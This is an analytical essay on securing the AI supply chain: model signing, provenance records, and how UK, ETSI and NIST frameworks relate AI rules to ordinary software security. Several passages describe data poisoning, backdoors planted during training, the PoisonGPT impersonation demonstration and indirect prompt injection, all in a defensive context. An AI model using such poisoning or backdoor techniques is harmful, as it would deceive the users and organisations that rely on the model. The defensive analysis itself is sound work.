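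4. The program signs the manifest with the temporary key and enters the signature and certificate in a public log. The log returns a proof that the entry is there.
5. The developer publishes the signature, the certificate and the proof in a separate file next to the model, whose own files stay as they were.
6. A user who wants to check the model tells the program whose signature she expects. The program verifies the certificate, the signature and the proof, then hashes the files on her disk and compares each digest with the manifest. If any file differs, the check fails.

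The temporary key solves the problem with GPG signing on Hugging Face. The developer never needs the secret key again after signing, so they don't have to spend years protecting it from theft. Users can still check the model long after the certificate expires because the log keeps a record of the signing.

The log also protects the company named in the certificate. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a company can monitor the log for signing events, so a rogue insider cannot secretly release a model under its name. This works only if someone at the company watches the log. Developers who cannot or do not want to use Sigstore's identity service can use ordinary keys or certificates with the same signature format, but they then have to look after the keys.

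A single manifest keeps the parts of a model together. If a developer signed the weights and the tokenizer separately, an attacker or a careless administrator could combine the weights of one version with the tokenizer of another, and both signatures would still be valid. A manifest also lets a user check only the files she needs, which helps when a hub offers the same model in several formats.

CoSAI's members argued that models need their own signing tool, despite the many that exist for code, mostly because of models' size and number of files. They judged that existing approaches such as the Notary Project, which signs software containers, do not scale to large models. The one-framework view still holds up well for the principles and formats of model signing, since the hashes, the in-toto statement and the certificate all come from software security. The tools carry over only partly, because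 engineers still had to write a new program to apply these elements to models.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest case of a large publisher that routinely signs its models. According to CoSAI, it has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using the OpenSSF format. Google's engineers have also built a prototype with Kaggle, a hub that Google owns. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the prototype automatically signs a model during upload, under the identity of the uploader's Kaggle account, and then shows users the model's status. Authors keep their usual upload tools and don't need to know that signing takes place.

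Signing at upload is convenient, but somebody inside the developer's organisation could alter the weights between training and upload, and the hub would sign the altered version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication. Maruseac and colleagues want users to check a signature whenever a model changes hands, including when it arrives at a hub, is selected for an application or becomes the starting point for another model.

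Signature checking lags behind signing for AI models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, describes NVIDIA's signing as real adoption but finds that enforcement on the receiving side is still manual. Tools to automate it exist. Red Hat, for example, ships a component that can verify a model's signature before a server starts to use it, if an administrator has marked that workload for checking. Until such checks become the default, many signatures will protect only the users who choose to check them.

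CoSAI defines three stages of maturity. Organisations begin by signing models as sealed files, then link each signature to those of the model's dependencies, and finally attach structured records that a program can check against a policy. In September 2025 the OpenSSF software was still at the first stage, and its developers hoped to support signed provenance in a later release.

### What a valid signature proves

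If the engineer downloads the contract assistant's base model and the check succeeds, she knows that somebody in control of the maker's identity signed these exact files and that they haven't changed since. This rules out a corrupted download, as well as tampering by the hub's owner or by someone who hacked the hub.

Signing also offers some protection against impostors. In the PoisonGPT demonstration, researchers edited a popular model to spread misinformation and uploaded it under a name that looked legitimate. Google's team argues that signatures make such an attack detectable, because the altered model will either fail the check or be traceable to the person who signed it. This helps the engineer only if she knows which identity to expect, because an impostor can validly sign his own model under his own name, just as an attacker can build a copy of clausecut on a reputable platform.

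The maker's signature, like the data vendor's signature on the contract questions, does not cover anything that happened before signing, such as poisoning. Google (2025), announcing the software, promises that users can trust a model if its developers sign it during training and everyone verifies it at each step, provided the training infrastructure is trustworthy. Even if the infrastructure is perfect, the maker may be malicious, and Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) admits that signatures and provenance do not rule this out. CoSAI adds that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

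The proof also covers only the signed files. If an administrator quantizes the base model to fit a smaller server, the weight files change and the maker's signature no longer matches them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a verifiability gap. CoSAI recommends that whoever makes the new version sign it as a new artifact. Customers of a hosted model service have no model files to hash, so they cannot check a signature.

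Supporters of one framework reply that a signature was never meant to establish that a model is good. CoSAI recommends treating it as an identified party's claim that the model has a certain digest, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs, or that it has some property, such as a particular test score. The user decides whose claims to believe before checking any signature. If a claim turns out to be false, everyone can see who made it and stop trusting that party. CoSAI regards claims about properties as an addition that machine learning requires, but they need no new mechanism, because an in-toto statement can already carry a test result.

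The reply is persuasive, because software signatures have the same limit. Two clausecut maintainers could be dishonest, yet nobody concludes from this that clausecut needs its own framework. But holding a signer to account works only if someone eventually discovers the lie. A false test score is easy to expose, since anyone with the model and the test can rerun the test. A false assurance that a model contains no backdoor could go undetected for years, leaving the signer's good reputation intact.

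## The case for a separate framework: trained models break the assumptions

Supporters of a separate framework think trained models are hard to check at almost every point where software security relies on checking. Their best technical source is the paper by Cesarano and Monperrus, which measures dependencies and also describes four properties that ordinary software has, at least in part, and that AI systems lack.

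### Four gaps

| Property | What it means | What provides it in software | What goes wrong in an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | An outsider can check that an artifact is what its producer claims | Reproducible builds | Repeating a training run gives different weights |
| Versioning | An operator can fix a working combination of components and return to it later | Version rules and lockfiles, which list the exact version of every dependency | Some components depend on each other without any file recording it |
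| Observability | An operator can notice a change in behaviour and find the component that caused it | Compiler errors and crash reports | The answers get worse while the system keeps running |
| Traceability | Anyone can list what an artifact came from and what others made from it | The record of a build's inputs | Models have several parents, and their makers record the links only in part |

Training gives different weights each time partly because of rounding. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and graphics processors do not always add in the same order. These differences grow over millions of training steps. Suppose an attacker takes over the machines that train the contract assistant's base model and plants a backdoor. The training platform signs the provenance as usual. An outsider who suspects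 an attack and repeats the training on clean machines will get a different digest, but that would happen even without an attack, so the mismatch is not evidence of a backdoor. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto only move the user's trust from the artifact to whoever signs the attestation.

Users of most software have to trust the build platform too. But clausecut's maintainers could probably make their build reproducible if they worked at it, while the base model's maker could not. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest a way for outsiders to take only the training run itself on trust. Cleaning the data, converting file formats and quantizing the weights can all give the same output every time, so outsiders could check those steps with ordinary hashes.

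Supporters of a separate framework illustrate the traceability problem with LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion image-text pairs that developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in the dataset and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. No software tracked which models descended from the dataset, so nobody could automatically generate a list of them.

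Cesarano and Monperrus blame this partly on the formats, arguing that in-toto and SLSA can represent only repeatable steps with a single parent. This argument is weak because ordinary builds also have many inputs, and SLSA provenance can list them all whether or not the build is repeatable. A record for a merged model could list both parents. Their other explanation, that model makers have reasons to withhold information, is more convincing. A licence may forbid them to disclose the training data, they may regard the training procedure as a trade secret, and disclosure may expose them to lawsuits. A new format would not remove these motives.

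### A wrong answer without an error message

The contract assistant illustrates how a missing version record can cause a fault that nobody notices. A real embedding model converts each passage into hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the model converts a passage about termination into (0.9, 0.1) and one about payment into (0.1, 0.9). Someone asks which suppliers the company can drop at thirty days' notice, and the model converts the question into (0.8, 0.2). The search software scores each passage by multiplying its numbers by the corresponding numbers for the question and adding the results. The termination passage scores 0.74 and the payment passage 0.26, so the right passage comes first.

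Then an engineer installs a new embedding model. It may well be better, but it arranges its numbers differently and converts the same question into (0.2, 0.8). Nobody has rebuilt the index, so the stored lists still come from the old model. The termination clause now scores 0.26 and the payment clause 0.74, so the base model receives the payment clause and writes a fluent answer, perhaps that the company has no such suppliers.

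Every software check passes. The new model has a valid signature and the right digest. The package manager finds no conflict, because nothing declares that the index needs the old model. The SBOM correctly records the new model, and the dashboard shows normal response times. If the new model had produced longer lists, the search would probably have crashed and the engineer would have found the cause within minutes.

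As it is, the company may learn of the problem only from complaints, and then it has to work out what changed. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a similar system whose operators updated the embedding model, tightened an output filter and edited the model's standing instructions within the same two weeks. Without a record of which versions produced each answer, the operators cannot tell which change caused the problem.

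The proposed remedies are a lockfile for the whole system, recording which embedding model each index needs, and a tag on every answer listing the version of every component that helped produce it. Monitoring software would also check for statistical shifts in the answers, such as a change in their usual length or in how often the model refuses requests. In the index example, a much smaller fix would be enough. The index could store the digest of the model that made it, and the search software could check that it is using the same model before running. The fault came from an unrecorded dependency, and it has less to do with unreadable weights than the general argument suggests. Prompts are a harder case, because no digest can show whether a prompt tuned for one model will work with the next.

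Cesarano and Monperrus ask for new mechanisms across the whole chain, but do not argue for separate certificates, assessors or authorities. Someone could agree that all four gaps exist and still ask the maintainers of SLSA and the SBOM formats to fill them.

### Who wants separate rules, and why

Governments and standards bodies have gone further and written security documents for AI alone. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) justifies a separate code by stating that AI "has distinct differences to software". Its examples include data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. The government submitted the code to ETSI, a European standards organisation, as the basis for an international standard. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN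 304 223, 2025) keeps the code's 13 principles and most of its wording. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

Poisoning is the strongest reason for a separate framework. A reviewer who reads the script that trained the contract assistant's adapter will find correct code, because the poison is in the purchased questions. The Coalition for Secure AI, the industry group behind the model-signing guide, explains in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) that a model's knowledge is spread over a huge number of weights, so an attacker doesn't need to find a flaw in a particular piece of code. The attacker can instead influence what the model learns, sometimes just by putting text on web pages that a training crawler will later collect, and this takes little hacking skill.

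If the threats differ, the tests and the testers may have to differ too. ETSI recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to the AI system, and has a companion document on how to assess whether a system meets the standard. This is the closest any of these bodies comes to a separate assessment. Such testers may be scarce. The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), which reports on a public consultation about a draft of the code, notes concerns that the market might lack the skills to carry it out. Scarcity would be a reason to reserve AI specialists for work that only they can do, but a company could also do that within a single assessment.

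The consultation drew 123 responses. Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80% supported a voluntary AI code followed by a global standard, and 11% opposed it. Opponents who explained their position often said that no new standard was needed, and a few respondents were confused by the number of security codes the government was producing. The 80% support is weak evidence for a separate framework, because the question did not include the option of extending the software code to AI. The IET, a professional body for engineers, supported a global standard but objected that the proposals did not distinguish advanced AI from basic AI, or critical applications from consumer apps. If the IET is right, assessors may find it more useful to distinguish systems by how critical they are than by whether they use AI.

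None of these bodies wants AI developers to abandon the software rules. In its 2024 consultation, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the UK government expected organisations in scope to follow its software code as well, at a minimum. The final AI code describes itself as an addendum to the software code. In practice, a separate framework has meant adding a second document, and possibly a second assessment.

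### What the AI-only documents ask for

ASD's ACSC published its guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 and expanded it with its partner agencies in March 2026. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the edition of the expanded text from New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ), covers five kinds of component: data, models, software, hardware and third-party services. The agencies tell organisations to validate AI software "as they would with any other piece of software", and to treat AI hardware like any other technology. Nearly all the new advice is about data and models, with eight headings of protective measures for data and eleven for models.

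The agencies would want the engineer to put the company's purchased contract questions on an isolated machine, scan them for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and only then move them to the company's own systems. They also suggest training several models on different parts of a dataset and comparing the results, because a model that learned from poisoned rows may behave differently from the others. They admit that this extra work may be impractical where the risk is low. For models, they recommend file formats that cannot carry executable code, a register of approved versions, and regular tests of whether a model still behaves as expected.

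Some of this advice is hard to combine with the software methods it is meant to complement. To disrupt malware hidden in a downloaded model, the agencies suggest removing some of the weights, compressing the model or fine-tuning it. These changes, like quantizing, invalidate the maker's signature. The agencies also list reproducible builds as a protection for models, in which the developer releases the components and instructions, and the user builds the model and compares checksums. If Cesarano and Monperrus are right about training, the checksums will not match even when no one has tampered with the model.

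The Coalition for Secure AI focuses more on what developers should record. It wants a manifest of the training data that gives each source's exact version, origin and hashes, how much of it the developers used and how they processed it. The manifest should also cover fine-tuning and test data. The Coalition wants developers to protect the record of their data mix, such as 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from news and 5% from forums, because someone who altered these proportions could bias the model without changing any documents. Developers should also sign each checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and verify it before the next stage of training.

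One of the coalition's less familiar proposals is to record which machine learning library functions a model normally calls during training and testing, so that monitoring software can raise an alarm if the model later triggers an unexpected call to the file system or the network. The coalition also asks developers to pin their code dependencies to exact versions, check the hashes and scan for known flaws, which is standard advice for any software project.

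### The UK's two codes side by side

The UK government's *Software Security Code of Practice* appeared in May 2025, four months after the AI code. It has 14 principles for companies that sell software to other organisations. Since the same government wrote both codes, comparing them shows fairly directly what else it thought AI required. The table lists their provisions on suppliers and provenance, with the provision numbers in brackets.

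| Subject | AI code | Software code |
|---|---|---|
| Development process | Follow secure software supply chain processes (7.1) | Follow an established secure development framework (1.1) |
| Knowing the parts | Keep an inventory of assets and how they depend on one another (5.1) | Understand what the software is composed of (1.2) |
| Outside components | Assess AI-specific risks (2.4); justify in writing any poorly documented or poorly secured component, add protections, and tell users (7.2 to 7.2.2) | Assess the risks of taking in and maintaining third-party components (1.2) |
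| Outside providers | Carry out due diligence; the provider should follow the code (2.7) | No separate principle |
| Testing | Re-run evaluations on released models before using them (7.3) | Test software and updates before distributing them (1.3) |
| Origin of inputs | Record how and where public training data was obtained, and how the model uses it (8.2); this should include the source and date (8.2.1) | No separate principle |
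| Integrity of files | Publish hashes for model components shared with others (8.1.2) | Distribute software securely (3.1) |
| Place of production | Use dedicated environments for development and tuning (6.3) | Protect the build environment, and control and log changes to it (2.1, 2.2) |
| Later changes | Log changes to prompts and settings (8.3); tell users before updating a model (7.4) | Provide timely updates (3.5); give at least a year's notice before support ends (4.2) |

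The clearest addition is the record of public training data. The government's reason is that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. A developer who hears about a poisoned page can then at least use a list of web addresses and download dates to check whether it was in the training set. The software code of practice doesn't ask for such a record, although its principle on understanding a product's composition could be read to cover one.

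Some of the other differences come from the level of detail. The government wrote the software code for senior managers and put the technical instructions in separate guidance, so the absence of hashes from its 14 principles does not mean that software vendors can do without them. On a few points the software code is stricter than the AI code. It asks for a year's notice before support ends, while the AI code asks providers to tell customers about an upcoming model update but sets no minimum notice. A company that relies on a hosted model would probably benefit more from the year's notice.

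The codes also leave a gap for resellers. The UK government says a business that sells other people's models without developing or deploying them is probably covered by the software code and not by the AI code. But resellers are expected to follow only the software code's principles on maintenance, distribution and communication with customers, so they are not expected under either code to say where a model's training data came from.

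### How much of the AI standard is ordinary software security?

The main objection to a separate framework is that AI-only documents largely repeat what software security already requires. ETSI's standard is a good one for testing this claim because it divides its 13 principles into 72 numbered provisions, each of which can be classified as ordinary, adapted or new. An ordinary provision would apply just as well to a program without a model. An adapted provision involves a familiar activity, but what it requires depends on training data, prompts or other matters specific to AI. A new provision has no usual counterpart in software security.

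| ETSI principle | Ordinary | Adapted | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness of threats | 2 | 3 (1, 2, 2.2) | 0 |
| 2. Secure design | 3 | 6 (1, 1.1, 2, 3, 4, 5) | 0 |
| 3. Threats and risks | 6 | 1 (1) | 0 |
| 4. Human responsibility | 2 | 0 | 3 (1, 2, 3) |
| 5. Assets | 4 | 3 (2, 3, 4.1) | 0 |
| 6. Infrastructure | 4 | 2 (2, 3) | 0 |
| 7. Supply chain | 5 | 1 (3) | 0 |
| 8. Documentation | 2 | 4 (1.1, 2, 2.1, 3) | 0 |
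| 9. Testing | 3 | 1 (2.1) | 2 (4, 4.1) |
| 10. Communication with users | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 11. Updates | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 12. Monitoring | 1 | 2 (2, 3) | 1 (4) |
| 13. Disposal | 1 | 1 (1) | 0 |
| **Total** | **42** | **24** | **6** |

The numbers in brackets are the last part of ETSI's own numbering, so 2.2 in the row for awareness is provision 5.1.1-2.2.

On this count 58% of the provisions are ordinary, a third are adapted and 8% are new. Some of the sorting is debatable. Protecting confidential weights counts as ordinary, for example, because companies protect secret source code in much the same way. Another reader might move half a dozen provisions, but the new group would still be small.

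Three of the six new provisions concern human oversight of what the system produces. Two cover developers' checks that outputs do not reveal confidential details of the model or give users unintended influence over it, and one covers monitoring for gradual changes in behaviour. None of the six concerns suppliers or provenance. Principles 7 and 8, the two closest to the supply chain, contain seven ordinary provisions and five adapted ones.

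A supporter of separate rules can fairly object that counting provisions gives them equal weight. Publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy might take an afternoon, while working out how somebody could poison a dataset might take a specialist months. Repeating software guidance in an AI standard can also be useful. The Coalition for Secure AI worries about models whose developers have little security awareness, and those developers may never read a software standard. ETSI itself describes its document as a mixture of existing good practice and new measures.

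The objection is a better argument for having an AI document than for having a separate framework, because the standard supplies few of the mechanisms that Cesarano and Monperrus want. The standard calls for the sources of training data but sets no format that would let a program trace a model's lineage from one company to the next. A company that followed the standard would still have a fair chance of catching the outdated index in the contract assistant. ETSI requires an inventory that covers how components depend on one another, and it recommends new security testing after every major update. That testing could reveal the assistant's wrong answers if it included questions about the contracts. Both provisions are in the ordinary group.

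## The case for a common base with an AI layer

More than half of ETSI's AI standard is ordinary software security, so a company that already follows the software rules needs only the rest. Supporters of a common base want one set of general rules for every system and an AI supplement containing only the additions and adjustments that models and data require. NIST has done the most work on this approach, and the G7's inventory guidance is based on the same idea.

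NIST calls the supplement a profile when it builds on a list of practices or outcomes, such as knowing one's suppliers, and an overlay when it builds on a catalogue of controls. NIST explains that whoever writes an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance for one kind of system, and fill in blanks the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for flaws.

### Why add to the existing rules

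The main reason for a common base is that organisations can reuse their existing controls and procedures. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page about its planned overlays, says that many organisations already carry out the catalogue's controls and have procedures for planning and assessing them. AI systems also run on ordinary computers, so their security depends on controls that the organisation needs anyway. In its slides for the *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), NIST expects the controls for AI to be "largely" similar to those for any software and says that assessors can keep using its existing assessment guidelines. At the company with the contract assistant, the person who checks each year that former employees' accounts are closed could include the training machines in the same check.

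Supporters also want a shared vocabulary, so that security staff, AI developers and managers mean the same thing by "risk" and "control". This became slightly harder in the US after an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST renamed its projects but left older documents unchanged, so it now uses two names for the same technology.

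Third, a supplement can be short if it covers only real differences. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for the people helping to draft its AI profile, notes that encrypting stored model weights is no different from encrypting any other stored data. According to NIST, stakeholders have consistently felt strongly that the agency should build on existing practice and not create something new for AI. Their view deserves some weight, but people who attend NIST's cybersecurity workshops have probably already invested in NIST's frameworks.

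This position is close to that of Lai and Spring, who also accepted that some software practices would need additions. NIST goes further by publishing the additions, so a buyer and a supplier can refer to the same list.

### The SSDF for AI developers

NIST has finished only one of its three AI layers, SP 800-218A. This is an SSDF profile for developers of generative AI and other powerful general-purpose models. It keeps the SSDF's structure, so readers can see where the guidance for AI differs.

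Some tasks stay the same. PO.1.1 still calls for documented security requirements, and NIST adds only a recommendation that they cover model development too. The contract assistant's developers could extend their rule about installing packages to cover where they may download models. The original practice PS.1 protects code from unauthorised access and tampering, while the AI version also protects data and adds tasks for training data and model weights.

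Under PW.3, a new practice, developers should check data for signs of poisoning, bias and tampering before using it to train, test or fine-tune a model. They should also track the data's provenance when they know it, and include adversarial samples in training and testing so that the model learns to resist attacks.

The company needs PW.3 for the contract questions it bought, since no ordinary software practice would prompt anyone to check them for data poisoning. But the words "when known" leave a gap. If the data vendor won't reveal its sources, the company can follow NIST's recommendation by recording that it doesn't know them, without learning where the questions came from.

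An AI layer also has to be updated when its base changes. NIST wrote SP 800-218A for version 1.1 of the SSDF. Version 1.2 includes a practice on reliable updates, and someone will have to work out what it means for a model, because updating a model can improve most of its answers and make others worse.

### The Cyber AI Profile

The Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is NIST's voluntary guide to managing cybersecurity risk across an organisation. It lists about a hundred outcomes, such as having security requirements in supplier contracts, and lets each organisation decide how to achieve them. The preliminary draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through the outcomes one by one and adds advice on securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

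The CSF has a category for supply chains. The table shows its first eight outcomes and the draft's advice on securing AI systems.

| Supply chain outcome | Advice for securing AI systems |
|---|---|
| 1. Have a supply chain risk programme | Give the provenance of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware; count both training data and the inputs a model receives in use |
| 2. Agree on security roles with suppliers | Standard practices apply |
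| 3. Make supply chain risk part of general risk management | The practices stay the same, but treat data as seriously as software |
| 4. Know the suppliers and rank them by importance | Standard practices apply, though AI increases reliance on suppliers |
| 5. Put security requirements in contracts | Standard practices apply, but consider data as well as software and hardware |
| 6. Investigate suppliers before signing | Consider how trustworthy they are, how open they are about their data, and how they train and evaluate models |
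| 7. Track the risks from each supplier | Standard practices apply, and remain extremely important |
| 8. Include suppliers in incident planning | Standard practices apply |

Five of the eight entries say that standard practices apply, and the other three mostly extend familiar practices to data. This is good evidence for a common base, at least for managing suppliers. The entries are less helpful to someone who already accepts that data matters and wants to know what to do about it. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to ensure that a supplier's training methods and input data are accessible and transparent. The company can ask this of the maker of its base model, but a maker that keeps its training data secret will probably not disclose it for one customer.

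Some commenters on the draft found the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" ambiguous, because practices that are standard at a hospital may not be standard at a software company. Others thought it could hide real differences, since standard controls may not be able to handle stolen weights, malicious prompts or risky training data. NIST prefers to replace it with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", and to explain that the existing programme is sufficient in such cases, within acceptable risk.

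The new phrase is clearer and would also expose some mistakes. It could not stay in the entry on contracts, because that entry tells organisations to consider training data as part of the supply chain. NIST would have to acknowledge an AI-specific consideration instead. The same applies to the entry on supplier roles, where a neighbouring column recommends an AIBOM.

NIST received more than 1,400 comments by the end of January 2026 and held three working sessions in the spring. It had planned a full public draft for 2026, but in November the project's renamed web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The current draft is not binding, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) warns clients that regulators and plaintiffs may come to treat it as a benchmark, and that the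 Pentagon will probably consider it when setting security rules for the AI it buys.

### The control overlays

NIST's third layer is more detailed. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, and the overlays will adapt it to different uses of AI. The overlays were known as COSAiS until NIST renamed them COSIS in October 2026. NIST (2026) published an outline of the first overlay in January. It covers predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies things, and its two example uses are predicting when machines need maintenance and screening job applicants.

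To write an overlay, NIST starts with its own list of attacks on AI and matches each attack to controls that could prevent or limit it. It then identifies the controls an organisation should already have, which it assumes are the catalogue's baseline for systems of moderate importance. Finally, it adapts the chosen controls to the example uses.

The outline lists two supply chain controls for the overlay, Provenance (SR-04) and Component Authenticity (SR-11), but has no adapted text for either. It does adapt the vulnerability scanning control (RA-05), which applies to bought components as well as the company's own code. The table shows that change and a hypothetical adaptation of the provenance control for the contract assistant.

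| Control | In the general catalogue | Adapted for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanning (RA-05) | Scan at a frequency, or by a random process, that the organisation chooses | NIST's version: scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that reflect the risk |
| Provenance (SR-04) | Document, monitor and maintain valid provenance for the systems, components and associated data that the organisation chooses | An illustration, not NIST's text: do this for the base model, the adapter, the embedding model and the contract questions |

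In both cases, the requirement stays the same and only what goes in the blank changes. The provenance control already mentions data, so it covers datasets as written. But the adapted control doesn't define valid provenance for a model, and an assessor would need that definition before passing or failing one. RA-05 has a similar weakness. NIST wants organisations to extend their scanning to model artifacts, but a scanner that looks for known flaws in a library will not recognise a backdoor in a model's weights.

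NIST's work on the overlays is behind schedule. It first hoped to publish a draft overlay in late 2025, then by the end of June 2026. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was updated on 20 October 2026 and lists nothing later than the January outline. NIST plans to finish all the overlays in 2027 if it has the resources, and using them will be voluntary.

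### One assessment of the contract assistant

The contract assistant generates text, so it will need the overlay for generative AI, which NIST has not yet drafted. But the sample controls for predictive AI are general enough to show how the division would work. The table combines them with SP 800-218A and the draft profile.

| Subject | Once, for the whole assistant | In addition, for the models and data |
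|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Rank them and put security terms in their contracts | Ask the model makers and the data vendor about their data, and the makers about training and evaluation |
| Access | Give people and programs only the access they need | Give each training job and model service its own identity, and restrict it to particular datasets and models |
| Configuration | Record the approved set-up | Include the model's settings and the data pipeline |
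| Changes | Analyse the likely effects before making a change | Consider how the change could alter the model's behaviour |
| Known flaws | Scan the servers and the 200 packages | Scan again after a significant change to a model |
| Bought data | Scan the files for malware | Examine the contract questions for poisoning before training |
| Release | Test the software | Keep the model out of use until it meets set measures of quality |
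| Leaks | Block unauthorised transfers of data | Test whether an attacker can extract training data by questioning the model |

One assessor could handle the middle column and much of the right-hand one. Asking a data vendor one more question, or adding model settings to a configuration record, takes no special training. The company would need a specialist to look for poisoned questions, test for leaks and judge changes in the model's behaviour. The specialist could work within the same assessment and report under the same headings.

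The row on changes covers the outdated index that led the assistant to the wrong clauses. Analysing the effects of a change is an ordinary control in the baseline that NIST assumes everyone has. In the overlay, NIST adds that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour, and extends the analysis to the data pipeline. An engineer who followed this advice would have had good reason to check what depended on the old embedding model before replacing it, but she would have had to work that out herself, because the overlay doesn't require a record linking an index to its model.

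### Does the layer stay small?

The overlay is tiny so far if measured by the number of new rules. The January outline adapts the text of 11 sample controls without changing what any of them requires. Vulnerability scanning is the only control with a blank filled in. All 11 have added discussion of how to apply them to AI.

The overlay looks bigger as a list of things to do. Six of the 11 controls are outside the baseline, so a company that had done everything NIST assumes would still have to add them. NIST proposes another 48 controls for the same overlay and says the list is incomplete. Some of these, such as automatic voltage controls for power equipment, seem to have little to do with AI. The overlay is only one of four planned volumes of controls, and a company that uses several types of AI may need more than one.

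The evidence from the Cyber AI Profile is also mixed. Gideon Rasmussen, a security practitioner who sent NIST comments on the draft, counted 428 guidance entries, of which 151 (35%) contain the phrase "Standard cybersecurity practices apply". Many other entries add little new, such as advice to review policies more often because AI changes quickly. The draft still has about 70 pages of tables, which readers have to search to find what differs for AI. Rasmussen suggested merging the columns and labelling each entry for organisations that develop AI or for those that only use it.

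Users keep asking for additional guidance. NIST's report on the January workshop lists ideas for making it more specific, and people who commented on the draft wanted it to cover AI agents, which act with little human supervision. NIST considered a separate section on agents, additions to selected outcomes, or additions to every outcome. Its sample of the last option shows how an AI layer can grow by repeating existing advice. The draft already advises giving AI systems unique and traceable identities. The sample advises giving agents unique identities with traceable credentials and narrowly limited access, so only the limits on access are new.

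NIST could have tracked this growth easily. It had the option of labelling each outcome by whether the AI considerations differed from ordinary ones to a minimal, significant or substantial degree. A company could then have gone straight to the outcomes labelled substantial, and NIST could have justified leaving the minimal ones blank. The agency chose to omit all ratings, on the grounds that priorities vary between organisations and change quickly. That is a good reason to drop priorities but a weaker reason to drop the label, which would have described the guidance without telling anyone what to do first.

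Improving the base can also keep the AI layer small. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, lists an update to NIST's general incident response guidelines as future work. If the update covers AI, organisations will find the advice in the document they already use. NIST is also exploring new resources for model developers, so it may both improve the base and add to the AI layer.

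An AI layer, however long, is not a second framework, because it can't be used without the base. NIST's overlays are of little use to a company that hasn't implemented the underlying SP 800-53 controls. ETSI's AI standard repeats the ordinary security measures, so a company with no security programme can use it. A common base therefore suits established organisations best. A start-up that trains models and doesn't already use SP 800-53 would have to adopt a large catalogue of controls before a short overlay could help it, and might reasonably prefer ETSI's 72 provisions.

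### Three layers from one agency

NIST's three AI layers overlap considerably. Both the profile and the overlay contain advice on giving AI systems their own identities, and NIST has a separate project on agent identities. All three layers deal with poisoned data. SP 800-218A recommends that developers look for it before training, the profile cites it as a reason to verify data integrity, and the overlay lists it as something monitoring tools should detect.

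NIST says the documents have different purposes. The profile is for planning and discussing risk, the overlays are for implementing controls, and SP 800-218A is for model developers. This is reasonable, since a manager and a training engineer need different amounts of detail. NIST's general frameworks (the CSF, SP 800-53 and the SSDF) already overlap in much the same way, and the AI documents reproduce that duplication.

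Duplication matters less if the documents refer to one another. Each entry in the profile lists related controls from SP 800-53, so a company can do the work once and count it toward both. The links to SP 800-218A are weaker. NIST says a mapping between its practices and the SP 800-53 controls would benefit developers, but describes the resources for it as pending. Until it exists, the company has to decide whether its check of the contract questions satisfies a control in the overlay as well as PW.3. Williams and colleagues' experience with ten software frameworks suggests that matching controls takes effort and that many matches will be loose.

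### Sectors, or roles?

It may be better to divide the rules by sector than into software and AI. A hospital's AI system and its ordinary software share patients, regulators and the consequences of failure, while a hospital's AI system and a clothing shop's may share only a technique. Dong and colleagues make a similar argument about software, finding that general guidance often neglects constraints such as real-time control of machinery and safety regulation. Only four of the 12 frameworks they list are for particular sectors (education, finance, energy and health).

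NIST presented the Cyber AI Profile as an addition to a family that already includes profiles for sectors such as manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. When it explained why it wanted to remove priorities from the AI profile, NIST acknowledged that they can work well in a sector profile, but said that a technology profile has such varied users that it is hard to find priorities that suit them all. It also worried that a company using two profiles would have to reconcile conflicting priorities, and that companies in the same sector might do so differently. Without priorities in the AI profile, the sector profile would set them and the AI profile would explain what is technically different about AI. Profiles for satellite networks and for navigation and timing services already work without priorities.

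But sector rules don't remove the need for an AI layer. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US banks, has written a framework for examiners who assess how banks use AI in activities such as lending and fraud detection. It covers areas including vendors, cybersecurity, data governance and testing (OCC, 2026). If every regulator writes its own framework, each will have to explain data poisoning, and a company that sells the same model to banks and hospitals may have to answer the same question in two formats. A shared technical layer would let regulators explain data poisoning once.

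Dong and colleagues' solution is also less sector-specific than their criticism. They organise their 80 questions by supply chain stage, by how demanding each measure is, and by whether the person responsible produces, operates or consumes the software. Rasmussen's proposed labels for AI developers and AI users would similarly divide the guidance by role, and NIST plans a separate overlay volume for developers.

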